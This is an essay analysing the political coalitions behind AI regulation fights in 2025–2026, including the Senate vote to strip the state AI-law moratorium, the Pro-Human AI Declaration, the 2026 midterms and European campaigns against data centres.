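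Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that Microsoft and Meta made the ban on enforcing state AI laws a top priority, and that the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tied the ban to federal money. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Maria Cantwell, the committee's leading Democrat, accused Republicans of holding $42 billion in broadband funding hostage until states gave up enforcing their AI laws.

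The opponents, who had little else in common, included the Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. StateScoop describes a letter from more than 260 state legislators, representing all 50 states, whose concerns ranged from deepfake scams to discrimination by algorithms. Forty state attorneys general called the plan "irresponsible", and 17 Republican governors also objected. Cantwell's office, quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, listed the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress among the plan's opponents.

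Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, became the decisive figure. She worried that the ban would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 to stop AI from copying people's likenesses, which matters a great deal to musicians in Nashville. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* describes a compromise she reached with Cruz to cut the ban to five years and exempt certain state laws. Critics pointed out that even an exempt law might fail if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Within about a day, Blackburn said the language had problems and abandoned the deal.

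She then joined Cantwell, the Republican Susan Collins and the Democrat Ed Markey on an amendment to remove the ban altogether. The Senate passed the amendment at about 4:30 a.m. on July 1, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

The final vote makes the opposition to the ban look stronger than it was. Cruz voted to remove his own provision, and the only vote against the amendment came from Thom Tillis, who opposed the whole budget bill, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Jim Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said in a statement carried by WPLN that only hours earlier the ban had looked as if it might survive. Republicans held 53 seats, so the other 47 senators needed four Republicans to remove it. Collins was one, and Josh Hawley and Rand Paul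 had signed a letter of opposition with Blackburn the week before, so Blackburn's vote could have been the fourth. Once the ban was clearly going to lose, senators had no reason to go on record defending it.

Cruz blamed China, Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups". The coalition's breadth clearly helped here, because it was hard to make the dispute partisan while Republican governors were on the other side.

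As Leicht pointed out, the opponents only had to agree that they disliked preemption. If states keep their laws, a conservative state can restrict chatbots for children, a liberal state can outlaw discriminatory hiring software, and the Teamsters can ask for human drivers wherever they have the votes.

### Preemption after the vote

The industry and its allies kept trying to preempt state AI laws. Late in 2025, House Republican leaders looked for a way to add preemption to the annual defense bill but gave up for lack of support. In December, President Trump issued an executive order intended to keep states from introducing their own AI regulations. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *The AI surge* criticizes the order. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress, and Trump asked for preemption again in his March 2026 framework.

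In October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have set federal safety rules and overridden some state laws. According to The Next Web, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws because it was "not precise enough".

Anthropic's bill was harder for a coalition to handle than Cruz's ban because it offered something in return. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI might accept weaker state laws on hiring software or chatbots in exchange for strong federal rules for the most advanced models, but a civil-rights group would lose what it had fought for in 2025. Cruz's ban gave neither side much reason to leave the other.

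### What the declaration includes and omits

The Future of Life Institute has organized the broadest joint statements. In October 2025 it published a short statement whose only demand was a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. A preamble listed several fears, from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to extinction. Critch recommends roughly this approach for people who sign the same statement for different reasons. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence the following September, but the statement may have had little influence on the proposal, since Sanders had his own reasons.

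*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* is much more ambitious. It came out of a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026 and contains 33 principles under five headings. The Future of Life Institute lists endorsers including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Public Citizen and PauseAI, along with the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Individual signers include Ralph Nader, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. The list also contains duplicates and a sports photography website, so its length is a poor measure of the coalition's strength.

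Comparing the text with what each group usually asks for shows whose demands survived.

| Group | Usual demand | What the declaration offers |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety advocates | A pause or ban on the most powerful systems, independent oversight | A ban on superintelligence for now, off-switches, independent review before development |
| Populist and religious right | Protection of children, no legal personhood for AI | Both, and protection for family and faith |
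| Critics of hype | Honest claims, no rescue for a bubble | Accurate accounts of what systems can do, no government bailouts |
| AI ethics researchers | Documentation, accountability, bans on some uses | Legal liability and a way to trace the causes of harm, but nothing specific on discrimination |
| Socialists | Public or cooperative ownership | Benefits shared "broadly", but nothing on ownership |
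| Unions | Bargaining rights over AI | Democratic support for decisions about work, but nothing on bargaining |
| Artists | Licenses and payment | A right to delete personal data from training sets, but nothing on copyright |
| Environmental and local groups | Limits on data centers, disclosure of resource use | Nothing |

The safety advocates' demands come first in the declaration and are the most specific, while the unions and artists got general language. Leicht had feared that larger partners would push the safety demands aside. One likely reason they didn't is that a safety organization called the meeting and published the text. The declaration fits well with Leicht's underlying point that control of the drafting matters more than the number of allies.

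The omissions may also have kept the coalition together. Waging Nonviolence's *The fight over data centers is dividing the labor movement* describes blue-collar and white-collar workers on opposite sides, because members of the building trades earn their living from construction. A clause against data centers might have lost the declaration some labor support, and leaving it out did little harm, since opponents of data centers were already winning locally without a national statement. But nobody outside the meeting can tell whether anyone proposed a clause on water or copyright and failed to get it included.

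Endorsers of the declaration committed to very little, since they agree only with "the spirit" of its principles. Project Liberty Institute, which promotes an internet controlled by its users, added that some provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration" before they become policy. Competition would be the first source of trouble, because the declaration opposes both AI monopolies and a race to superintelligence. Signers can support both principles in general terms, but an antitrust law would have to reconcile the two, since more competition between AI companies could speed up the race.

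### The midterms and the statement on Anthropic

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, focusing on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. These themes are close to the ones that did best in the message tests. WilmerHale's list does not include extinction, as one would expect from Social Change Lab's results.

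The result is weak evidence that AI as an issue wins elections. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, such as the 40 that went against data centers. The industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, but in a wave election any group that backed enough Democrats would have done well. Showing that the money mattered would require comparing similar districts where the groups did and did not spend.

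The midterms changed what a coalition can reasonably ask for. Under a Republican Congress, opponents of preemption mostly had to block legislation. According to Transformer, strong AI legislation has now become much more likely. Leicht's doubts about broad alliances are specifically about passing such legislation.

Two weeks after the election, the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organized the 2023 statement on extinction, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. The Next Web reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven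 Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The accelerationists' signatures make this the strangest coalition, since every other group in this dispute opposes them. A safety researcher could sign because he thinks Anthropic is moving too fast. An accelerationist could sign because he thinks Anthropic uses frightening warnings to win rules that would burden its competitors. If those were their reasons, their agreement would be close to Mongin's spurious unanimity. The researcher would want Congress to pass a law to slow Anthropic down, while the accelerationist would want no law at all.

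The statement could still do some good. Investors and customers may want to know that so many experts distrust a company's reputation for safety, and the signers' motives don't affect whether the charge of inconsistency is true. But not all 1,000 signers necessarily support regulation.

### Blocking laws and writing them

Mixed coalitions have succeeded mostly at stopping things. Organizers writing in Waging Nonviolence say the two most common victories against data centers, a canceled project and a moratorium, are both "reactive". The mix of members may not be the reason, because blocking is easier for any coalition. Suppose a bill has to pass a committee, the House, the Senate and the president, with a 70% chance at each stage. Its chance of becoming law is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Its opponents have a 76% chance of stopping it, even though the bill is favored at every stage, because they need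 to win only once.

The advantage shrinks when the other side can try again. With the same hypothetical numbers, a coalition that has to defeat five such bills in a row would succeed only about 25% of the time. Opponents of preemption face this problem, since they can win by 99 to 1 and see the same proposal return within months. A federal law that settled the matter in their favor would help them more than another such win.

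Two European campaigns against data centers show how a coalition formed to block a project can win something more lasting. In 2021 Meta proposed a 200-megawatt data center on farmland outside Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people. Farmers, residents and Extinction Rebellion opposed it. Some disliked its size, some resented officials who had negotiated for two years while keeping the company's name secret, and many objected to giving scarce renewable power to a foreign corporation. The council approved the project that December.

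The opponents had also been lobbying the national parliament, because the state owned part of the land. Within months the government suspended new data centers of this size, a party opposed to the project won a majority on the council, and the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of the land. Meta gave up the project in July 2022. The Netherlands then restricted data centers above 70 megawatts to two designated sites. The coalition's members could support that rule without agreeing about climate change or secrecy, because a limit in megawatts at named places satisfied each of them.

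In Ireland, a coalition united behind a data center moratorium bill, but the pause that began in 2021 came from the grid operator, which stopped connecting data centers around Dublin because it feared blackouts. Opponents got what they wanted for four years, but the pause lapsed in December 2025 because they had not won the argument for a law that would have kept it in place. Data centers used 23% of the country's electricity last year, up from 5% a decade earlier.

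Zeewolde is evidence that mixed coalitions can do more than obstruct, but it concerned one physical object that everybody could see. Mixed coalitions also supported SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but lobbyists and governors weakened both bills. Leicht predicted a different failure, in which a group's coalition partners give up its demand.

No national campaign has yet produced a clear case of that. The opponents of preemption had nothing to trade in July 2025. The declaration omitted demands from the left, but it was not binding. Local measures on data centers do not regulate how companies train advanced models, as Leicht would have expected, but safety advocates seldom led those campaigns, and their neighbors had made them no promises. Sanders and Casar's bill even makes the ban on superintelligence its central provision, although it has not gone through the bargaining needed to pass it.

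The first real test of a broad coalition may come in 2027, if a Democratic Congress negotiates a federal AI law that Trump is willing to sign. His administration wants to preempt state AI laws, and safety advocates want controls on the most powerful models. A bill that gave each side part of what it wants would leave unions, civil-rights groups and parents with fewer state laws to rely on, and safety advocates would have to decide whether to support it.
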